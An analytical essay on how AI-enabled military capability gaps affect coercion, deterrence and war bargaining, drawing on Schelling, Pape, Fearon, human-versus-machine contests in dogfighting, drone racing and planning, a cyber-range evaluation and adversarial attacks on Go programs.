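# Capability gaps between AI-controlled and human-operated forces, and what they do to coercion and bargaining

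## What coercion is, and what a capability gap means

In the study of war and diplomacy, coercion means getting an opponent to choose what you want by threatening harm or inflicting a limited amount of it. Most of what scholars know about it comes from conflicts in which people aimed and fired the weapons. Armed forces now also use machines that find, follow and strike targets with little human help, and some react faster than any person could. If one side's machines act faster and hit more precisely than the other side's people can, must the weaker side give in?

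A capability gap is a lead in speed, precision, numbers or cost that the other side cannot match during the conflict. It helps the side that has it win fights, but does not necessarily help that side make an opponent hand something over.

### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something without needing the opponent's consent, and its success depends on how strongly the opponent can resist. Coercion depends on what the opponent wants and fears. A tank can push through a crossroads whatever the other drivers want, but a car has to rely on the other drivers' fear of a crash.

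The main limit of brute force is that it can only accomplish what needs no collaboration, and better weapons do not remove that limit. Schelling gives an example from unarmed combat, where a few blows will disable a man, but forcing him to walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he uses his own legs. A capability gap may let an army destroy a garrison in an afternoon, but someone on the losing side still has to sign the treaty or order the remaining troops to stop, and that person can refuse.

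One event can be coercion for some of the people in it and brute force for others. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position with no infantry present, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered. The machines coerced those soldiers but not the Russian government, which lost a position and kept fighting. Schelling made the same point about London in 1940, where the bombs terrified residents but Churchill's cabinet treated them as a cause of late trains and lost work. Soldiers' surrender to robots is therefore weak evidence of what their government will do.

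### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that keeps an opponent from acting. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, is coercion that makes an opponent act, stop or give something up. They differ mostly in who has to move first. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, indefinitely if deterrence works, whereas a compeller has to start something and keep it going until the opponent complies. The compeller therefore needs an action it can bear for that long.

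Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off complying indefinitely. The deadline must be long enough for the target to comply. Faster weapons help less here than one might expect, because they shorten the time needed to carry out the threat but not the time needed to comply. A government that must evacuate a province needs weeks, however quickly the other side can strike.

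Complying with a compellent threat is also public and often humiliating, while a deterred government can claim that it never meant to attack. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, Biddle (2020) cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. She argues that the will to gain or hold what is at stake usually matters more than raw power.

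### Punishment and denial

A coercer can threaten punishment, which is harm to something the target values, as in "Leave the province or we will go on wrecking your power stations." It can also threaten denial, which means convincing the target that its military plan will fail, so that the target expects to gain less by resisting. An air force practises denial when it destroys the bridges and supply trucks an army needs to hold the province.

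*Hammer and Anvil* (2022), by the political scientist Robert Pape, summarizes his study of 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to 1991. He found that coercion most often succeeded through denial and rarely, if ever, through punishment. In his account, precision added little to attacks on economic and political targets, because air forces could already destroy those with large numbers of unguided bombs. It made a large difference against tanks, trucks, command posts and bridges, which earlier air forces could seldom hit even with thousands of bombs. If he is right, a lead in precision helps a force coerce by denial far more than by punishment.

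It also adds little against an opponent who offers few such targets. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make North Vietnam end a guerrilla war in the South. Similar bombing in 1972 had at least modest success, which Pape attributes to the North having switched by then to a conventional invasion, with massed forces that aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop. According to War on the Rocks, scholars have criticized his categories as too mechanistic, and real campaigns do mix them, since a blockade starves both the army and civilians. Pape also warns that even when coercion works, it seldom saves much time or expense compared with winning the war outright.

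### Both halves of a threat

A threat works only if the target believes that defiance will bring the harm and that compliance will avert it. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that stopping means no shot. The assurance is the promise that a side that complies will not be harmed anyway.

Schaub (2009) describes the target's decision as a comparison between the expected values of defying and complying, and a bare version of that comparison shows why the assurance matters so much. Let the disputed thing be worth *V* to the target. If the target defies, it keeps the thing with probability *p* and suffers harm *C* with probability *t*. If it complies, it loses the thing and suffers the same harm anyway with probability *q*. Complying is the better choice when

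−*qC* > *pV* − *tC*, which is the same as (*t* − *q*)*C* > *pV*.

Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *C*. The harm's leverage depends on the difference between *t* and *q*. Suppose the stake is worth 10, the target has an even chance of keeping it, and the threatened harm is 20. With *t* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the left side is 16 and the right side is 5, so the target should comply. If *q* rises to 0.8, the left side falls to 2 and the target should fight, even though the threat is as large and believable as before.

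A capability gap can raise *C* and *t* and lower *p*. It does not lower *q*, and the target may find it harder to believe promises of restraint from a side that can strike while losing little. Survey experiments have tested this possibility. Coercers also tend to misjudge *V*. Downes, whom Biddle quotes, thinks they underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation and so offer too little in return for compliance.

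### Four forms of advantage

Precision and numbers both change who would win, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers about software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. According to The Decoder's summary, CSIS reported that the software raises the hit rate of small pilot-flown drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an opponent without the software would need between three and a half and eight times as many drones to score the same number of hits. The figures come from people who use or sell these systems, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

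Software can also help make up for a shortage of soldiers. Ukraine hopes a smaller army can hold off a larger one if each operator has fewer decisions to make and can perhaps run several drones at once, according to *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian account of Business Insider's reporting.

Machines can let a government win with less money and fewer deaths among its soldiers. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, and Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, some of which would otherwise have put soldiers at risk. A government that expects to lose few soldiers may carry out threats that it would once have dropped. The effect on bargaining is less clear. A costly signal is an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, and a threat that requires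 little money and risks few lives to make or carry out is a poor one, so it reveals little about how much the government cares.

Cheap, unmanned forces also take away one of the weaker side's sources of leverage. Schelling remarked that the threat of a crash does not work against an unmanned vehicle, since nobody inside it is afraid. A weaker side that used to rely on killing soldiers has to threaten something else its opponent values, perhaps shipping or cities. Its retaliatory leverage is the harm it can still do, on or off the battlefield, and a capability gap at the front may leave most of that leverage intact.

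Speed of decision mainly changes how fast the balance shifts. It can also settle a single engagement, as when a missile is seconds from a ship, but its larger effect is on the time available for talking. Schelling thought nuclear weapons differed from bayonets more in how quickly they could kill people than in how many they could eventually kill. A war short enough for one person to stay awake throughout leaves little room for reflection or central control. A side that loses its air defences in an hour may have no chance to offer terms, while one that loses ground over two years has many. Fast shifts also give each side a reason to act before the other. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, expects that same pressure to push states into building autonomous weapons before they consider the strategic questions.

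These effects overlap. Precision saves money, and numbers can make up for slowness. Still, a claim that AI "gives an advantage" is hard to assess without knowing which of the four effects it refers to.

### Who makes the decision

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. One common scheme, which Leys takes from Human Rights Watch, classifies weapons by whether a person is in the loop (choosing and engaging targets), on the loop (watching and able to override) or out of it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dislikes such scales because one system may control different parts of a mission to different degrees. Its objection is fair, but for questions about coercion, the most useful thing to know is whether a person approves each action.

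In a human-operated system, a person chooses and carries out the actions, on the spot or remotely. The ground robots in a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 were human-operated. They had no crews, but CSIS found that operators steered them manually.

In an AI-assisted force, software proposes or ranks actions and people approve them. The tools that the Pentagon announced in June 2026, which scan intelligence and offer commanders options, are a typical example. Ukraine's Bumblebee drone is a borderline case, because people choose the target but software can complete the attack. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. A pilot and a navigator flew a Bumblebee there, confirmed the target against a map and flipped a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down, but its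 software guided it into the building.

An AI-controlled system selects and carries out its actions without a person approving each one. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is an old example. Crews can set it to track and fire on incoming missiles by itself, because waiting for a sailor's approval could lose the ship. A newer example is Russia's V2U drone. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered V2Us found a computer running target-selection software and, in variants from late 2025, no communications hardware. This appears to conflict with the CSIS finding that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. The missing radio proves that nobody steers the drone after launch, but not how freely or how well the software picks its targets. McAuliffe also thinks that drones with autonomous features remain a small share of the millions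 in use.

The trend is toward more machine control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Currently, a person initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. By December 2026 an internal memo had set deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

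Evidence about one degree of human control may not apply to another. A machine that reacts faster than a pilot may lose that advantage if an officer has to approve every shot. An AI-assisted force may owe part of its success to people who caught the software's mistakes. The setting also matters. Phalanx works at sea against fast incoming objects, but that is little evidence of how such a system would perform on a street with civilians.

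Leys warns that a state cannot be certain when its own autonomous weapons might fire first. A commander in that position can readily make a threat, but has trouble vouching for the promise that goes with it, that nothing will happen if the opponent stops.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Contests between machines and people measure the capability gap directly, but under fixed rules and without bargaining. With bargaining models, researchers assume a gap and derive the bargaining range, which is the set of settlements both sides should prefer to fighting, so the conclusions are only as good as the assumptions. In survey experiments, researchers can change one feature of a threat and hold the rest constant, but respondents risk nothing by defying it.

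The historical record covers governments with a great deal at stake, but stronger states chose whom to threaten, and nearly all of it predates AI. Wargames and simulated crises can explore situations that no war has yet produced, although the players know they will survive. Recent wars involve both real stakes and recent weapons. Where AI was used in them, it mostly assisted people, and the two sides differed in so many other ways that its effect on the outcome is hard to isolate. Assessments of nuclear forces cover the hardest case for the stronger side, an opponent that can lose every battle and still destroy cities, but much of the relevant information is secret.

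## Contests between machines and human operators

In a controlled contest, a machine and a person are scored on the same task. The machine can win by reacting sooner, aiming or steering more precisely, or making better decisions. Speed and precision mostly help within a single engagement, while a war also depends on judging which engagements to fight. Organisers usually give the machine help that an enemy would not, such as exact positions or a fixed course, and it may not do as well without them.

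### Air combat

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) helped run the final at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. A program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's 16 to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at varying altitudes.

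If the program and the pilot were equally good, the program would win all five fights about once in 32 tries. The result is decent evidence that the program was better than this pilot in this simulator, but he was only one pilot. The program seems to have won because of its precision. It won most of the fights with very accurate gunfire from ahead at the merge, the moment when the two aircraft first pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the other aircraft's plane of flight, and he still lost.

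The program always knew the exact position and motion of both aircraft. DeMay and colleagues call this "perfect state information" and list it among the unrealistic features of the trials. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* connects it to the program's fine control, since a machine can aim precisely only if it knows precisely where its target is. The laboratory tried to reduce this advantage by showing Banger matching information in his headset, but he had to read it off a display while flying. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from radar, cameras and the pilot's eyes, while the opponent tries to disrupt that estimate. The trials also did little to test judgement, because there was one opponent, no wingman and no decision about whether to fight. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*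 (2020), the program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the machine had won "in this limited environment."

DARPA then put such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In early flights it fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulation results. In 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first in-air test of its kind. The two aircraft came within half a mile of each other in 1,200-mile-an-hour exchanges, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, and the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over.

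These flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter safely close to another aircraft, but poor evidence about who would win, because DARPA and the Air Force released no score. In *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024), one of the programme's leaders said the work was "not primarily about dogfighting." According to the U.S. Air Force, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which is a lot of rework even if much of it was for safety.

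The most recent flights with a published account, in Sweden in May and June 2025, moved the contest to long range. The aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that by the third flight Centaur was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons, so in this report's terms it controlled the flying but only assisted the shooting. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* adds that the first two tests used a simulator, so only one of the three involved a real opponent.

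Long-range combat requires more judgement than a gunfight because a pilot has to decide when to close in, fire or turn away, usually with incomplete information. A radar aircraft supplied both Gripens with extra targeting data, and the testers switched off outside data in some runs to see how Centaur performed without it. They did not publish the results. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and executive at Saab, which has a commercial interest in the aircraft, said that it is no longer "a given" that a pilot will win against an AI-supported opponent. Helsing says that Centaur accumulated the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation. If that experience transfers to real combat, a force could replace the AI pilot of a lost aircraft by copying a file, while an opponent with human pilots would need years to train a replacement.

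### Drone racing

Drone races have produced more public scores than air combat, and they test machines on real aircraft. Human racers steer by live video from a camera on the drone. In 2019 a professional pilot flew a course in 6 seconds, and the best autonomous drone took 11, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field. By 2022 autonomous drones in Zurich were lapping significantly faster than expert pilots, but they had help from motion capture, a set of cameras around the hall that gave them their exact position.

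A University of Zurich drone called Swift raced without that help, using an onboard camera and motion sensors. It had learned to fly largely by trial and error in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in "Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning" (*Nature*, 2023) that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. An evenly matched drone would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the score shows that Swift raced at champion level but not that it was clearly better than the champions.

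Swift's advantage over human pilots was much larger in reaction time than in races won. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a command, while an expert pilot took about 220. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels roughly five metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. Swift had also trained on the race course, with known gate positions, but its designers had not trained it to continue after a crash.

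In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots in three knockout rounds in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where some of the work began, calls this the first win over human champions in an international competition. The Delft team's paper, *MonoRace* (2026), describes an indoor hall of 100 by 30 metres with 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. In one manoeuvre, the drone had to fly through an upper gate and dive straight back through a lower one. The organisers banned any outside positioning system. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) lists the permitted sensors as one forward-facing camera and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

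The next season, in January 2026, the human champion, MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. The drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, according to the organiser's press release, Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The drone lost the deciding race when it struck a gate and could not recover.

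*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in the opening races Kim often let the machine take the lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. His judgement made up for his slower reactions. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said that Kim could recover from a fall but her team's drone could not. Unfamiliar lighting could also confuse the drone's camera, and disturbance from a nearby drone could make it lose control.

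Some of these weaknesses would matter less in a war. An army that buys cheap attack drones by the thousand can tolerate losing many of them to crashes, whereas a racer who crashes loses the heat. Flying many drones together may be the harder problem. The Delft drone came only third in the 2025 race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. When four autonomous drones took off together in January 2026, two clipped gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course and one finished. The races also used fixed gates, whereas targets in a war can move, hide and jam sensors.

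### Planning

Faster planning is more useful to a commander than faster maneuvering, provided the plans are good. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies get about two weeks to write the tools, and military staff solve the same kinds of problem with and without them. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claim that the tools made decisions seven times faster in the first of these.

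In the second experiment, human staff and software had to choose the best available weapon for destroying an identified target. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as the staff. The two accounts can both be true because the staff also made mistakes.

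The software's speed also makes its plans harder to check. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No staff can check 300 plans for a subtle mistake about sensors. An officer who checks only a few keeps control but loses much of the variety. Trusting the software's ranking instead leaves most of the decision to the software.

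In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software did better on quality too. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48 percent of them viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software needed less than a minute and that the best tool reached 97 percent. The timings are approximate, since the Air Force describes the software as "up to 90% faster", which would mean nearly two minutes. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

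Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the conditions favoured the software in several ways. He had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Everyone got a briefing of about 20 pages beforehand, with figures for how likely each missile or jammer was to work. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the top tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could read.

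A commander at war rarely has a short, accurate and complete description of the enemy's weapons. The experiment did not fully model weather either, so staff introduced its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. The evaluators rated plans on paper, which is a weaker test than carrying them out against an enemy who adapts. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

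Still, the difference between 97 and 48 percent is large, though it reflects a limited kind of judgement, choosing among known weapons to meet a goal someone else had set. Later experiments have added little on this point. The Air Force held a larger one in May 2026, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again pointed to much faster decisions, though the analysis was unfinished. A further DASH event tested whether one set of tools could serve a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, from September 2026, reports on teamwork and procurement but gives no scores comparing machines with people.

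### Attacks on computer networks

Software that attacks a computer network mainly has to keep a long chain of decisions on track, and it does not need a steady hand or split-second reactions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the network. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, had finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody approved the model's individual steps, so it counts as an AI-controlled system.

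This comparison is weaker than a race, because the 20 hours are an estimate of human effort and nobody competed against the model. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

A simplified calculation shows how much that could matter. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an attacker who finishes three times in ten would be succeeding at about 96 percent of steps. A defender who cut that to 90 percent would leave the attacker finishing only about 3 percent of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, and a patient attacker can retry, but small obstacles still add up quickly over a long attack. Small gains add up too, so a modest improvement in the model can make a rare success routine.

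### Blind spots

A program that beats nearly everyone can still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, which programs have played better than the best humans since 2016. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

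The attacking program let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked program. The attack worked because KataGo misjudged one kind of position, not because of reaction time or precision. Nobody had noticed the flaw because normal opponents hardly ever produced that position.

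The problem proved hard to fix. In "Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the same encirclement. Go should be an easy case for the defence because the rules never change and both players see the whole board.

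How far this carries over to war is uncertain. The attacking program practised against KataGo for a very large number of games, and an army cannot practise like that against an enemy's missile software. But it can take apart the enemy machines it recovers, as Ukrainian analysts did with Russia's V2U drones, and watch how others behave over months of fighting. Kim needed only a few races to work out that the drone in front of him would eventually crash. A short war gives the weaker side less opportunity to learn, and discovering a blind spot probably helps it little once its air defences are gone.

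Drones running the same program can also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works against one may work against all of them. The same trick is less likely to work against every human pilot, because pilots differ. The drones' owner can quickly send a correction to all of them if it knows what went wrong. Until then, the stronger side cannot be sure how much of its advantage is real, and it may threaten a war in which it would do worse than its test results suggest.

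### From duels to coercion

In these contests, neither Banger nor Kim faced a demand they could refuse or had a way to threaten the other side. In the earlier comparison between defying and complying, a duel bears mainly on *p*, the target's chance of keeping what is in dispute. It doesn't measure how much the target values the stake or whether the target expects to be left alone after complying.

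Even *p* may change less than a lopsided score suggests. A government whose pilots lose dogfights five to nothing loses a province only if the other side can turn those victories into control of the ground, which also takes fuel, ammunition, intelligence and usually soldiers. Similarly, a large cut in planning time may shorten the whole strike cycle only slightly. If a strike takes 19 minutes to plan and three hours to arm, fly and assess, cutting the planning to one minute shortens the cycle by about 9 percent. Against a target that stays in view for ten minutes, though, the same 18 minutes could decide whether the strike happens. AI-assisted targeting in recent wars has been most useful where planning was the slowest step.

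The weaker side also has to believe the gap exists before the stronger side can use it for coercion. A simulated victory is easy to dismiss, and militaries tend to keep their most convincing results secret. A government could prove its advantage by demonstrating it openly, but the opponent could then study the demonstration for weaknesses. If the government hides its advantage, it may still win the war, but the opponent may defy a threat it would have yielded to had it known the odds.

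## Bargaining models of a one-sided advantage

Bargaining models start from the chance of victory, which duels help to estimate. Fearon set out a simple version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and many political scientists have since built on it. He wanted to explain why wars happen at all, since the two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the war eventually produced and avoided the deaths and expense.

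### The bargaining range

Suppose two governments dispute a province that they can divide at any point, and count the whole province as 1. If they fight, the strong side wins everything with probability *p*. (In the earlier comparison between defying and complying, *p* was the target's chance of keeping the stake.) War costs the strong side *a* and the weak side *b*, each measured as a share of what the province is worth to that side.

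Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the strong side, which should refuse any smaller share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to the weak side, which should never give up more than *p* + *b*. Any division in the bargaining range, where the strong side gets between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, leaves both better off than a war would.

If the strong side has a modest lead, with *p* at 0.6 and *a* and *b* both at 0.15, its share lies between 0.45 and 0.75, and the weak side keeps 25 to 55 percent of the province. Suppose the strong side then acquires machines that raise its chance of winning to 0.9 and, because it loses few soldiers, cut its cost to 0.02. It should now accept no less than 0.88. The weak side can keep at most 12 percent and may keep nothing, since *p* + *b* now exceeds 1.

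The weak side's best outcome has fallen by 43 points, 30 because the strong side is more likely to win and 13 because the strong side would lose less by fighting. An AI-assisted force that still sends pilots and infantry into danger might gain most of the 30 points but few of the 13.

If the weak side still has missiles that can reach the strong side's ports, *a* might rise to 0.45. The strong side should then accept as little as 0.45, so the weak side can again keep up to 55 percent. In this arithmetic, the ability to retaliate can fully make up for weakness at the front, even though the weak side's chance of winning is still only one in ten.

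However, 55 percent is the most the weak side can get. If the strong side can make one final offer and knows that the weak side would lose more by fighting than by giving up the province, it can still demand the whole province. If the two sides settle at the midpoint of the range, the missiles raise the weak side's share from 6 percent to about 28. The missiles' value therefore depends on which side can hold out longer in negotiations.

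The costs also depend on how much each side values what is in dispute. A thousand deaths may be a small *a* for a government defending its capital and a large one for a government that wants a distant island. The same machines can therefore give a government a wide margin in one dispute and hardly any in another.

Fearon assumes that there is one true chance of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently, and that neither side would rather gamble on winning everything than take a sure share. He also assumes that they can divide what they dispute. Governments can usually get around an indivisible prize, such as a throne or a holy site, by adding money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that they could even hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and skip the fighting. However, the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

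### Hidden strength and hidden costs

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, something must stop them from finding or keeping it when they fight. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and has reason to mislead the other about them.

Suppose the strong side has tested its machines in secret and puts its chance of winning at 0.9. Its opponent has not seen the results and still puts that chance at 0.6. With *a* at 0.02 and *b* at 0.15, the strong side insists on at least 0.88 and the weak side will concede at most 0.75, so they fight. The range disappears whenever the two estimates differ by more than *a* + *b*. That threshold was 30 points when *a* was 0.15 and is now 17, so a smaller misjudgment can lead to war when the strong side expects to lose less by fighting.

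Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better than the Russians how well its own reformed army could fight. Japan could not simply tell the Russians this, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop it.

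AI probably makes such disagreements more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. They add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

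The weak side can also hide how much a war would hurt it. In another version of Fearon's model, the strong side makes a single offer without knowing *b*. A larger demand gains it more if the weak side accepts, but is more likely to be refused. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. A strong side with a cost of 0.15 does best to demand 0.675, which carries a 25 percent risk of war. If its cost falls to 0.02, a refusal hurts it less, so its best demand rises to 0.74 and the risk of war rises to 47 percent.

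Retaliatory leverage has the opposite effect. With *p* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.02, the strong side should demand the whole province and accept a one-in-three risk of war. With *a* at 0.45, it should demand only 0.9, which the weak side will accept whatever its costs. Because of its missiles, the weak side then gets 10 percent of the province and a certain peace, though that share is much less than the 55 percent at the top of its range.

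### A gap that is still growing

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed balance of strength. If one side's lead is growing, the two sides may fight because of a commitment problem. Both may see the same acceptable deal, but the side that is getting stronger will later be able and tempted to break it.

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how large the effect can be. In it, the province yields a benefit of 1 in every period, and both sides value each period's benefit at 90 percent of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The strong side would win a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.95 from the next period on. A war reduces each side's payoff by a one-time 0.15.

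If the weak side fights now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning the whole stream, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.15 = 3.85.

If the weak side waits, the most the strong side can offer it in the first period is the entire province, which is worth 1. In every later period, the strong side will demand as much as the weak side will concede without fighting. This leaves the weak side 0.035 per period, a stream worth about 0.32 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.32, and the weak side does better to launch a preventive attack.

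Both sides would do better with a permanent 60–40 division, which would give the weak side 4 instead of 3.85. The strong side would promise this today, but next period it will gain by demanding more, and no court can stop it. This problem exists even if the strong side never intends to start a war. In Fearon's account, the weak side attacks because it fears the terms of the later peace, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

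These numbers rest on the assumptions that a war settles the division permanently and that the strong side later makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Who makes the offers matters little here. If the weak side made them, waiting would be worth about 1.59, still far below 3.85. The permanence of the settlement matters much more. If a war fixed the division for only three periods, after which the strong side could again dictate terms, fighting now would be worth about 1.19, and the weak side would do better to take the province for one period and wait. An attack that only delays a rival's lead is therefore worth much less than one that ends it, which also bears on proposals to sabotage a rival's AI programme.

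Assuming that the losses from war are small and occur only once also favours attacking. Powell prefers to assume that fighting permanently destroys a fraction of the prize, and he lets the weakening side make the offers. If that fraction is 15 percent, attacking is worth 3.4 to that side and waiting is worth at most about 2.7. If it is 30 percent, attacking is worth 2.8 and waiting up to 4.0, so the weakening side should wait. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the coming shift in power must be to make attacking worthwhile.

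Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when what one side can get by fighting rises, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the original example, the strong side's prospects improve by about 2.6, while peace saves only the two war costs, which total 0.3, so no offer can make up the difference. The speed of the rise matters as well as its size, because a slow rise leaves time to adjust the terms in small steps. Military software could produce unusually abrupt shifts, since armed forces can install an update everywhere far faster than they can build a fleet.

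The weaker side might also doubt that its rival's lead will last. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage from AI short-lived. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the strong side can make its promise believable, using the case of a United States that might gain a very large lead in AI. It raises two difficulties. A penalty that would deter a government from breaking its word today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial once that government dominates everyone else. The government's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because the people in office want more once they can have it. A peaceful record under the old balance of power gives little evidence on either point.

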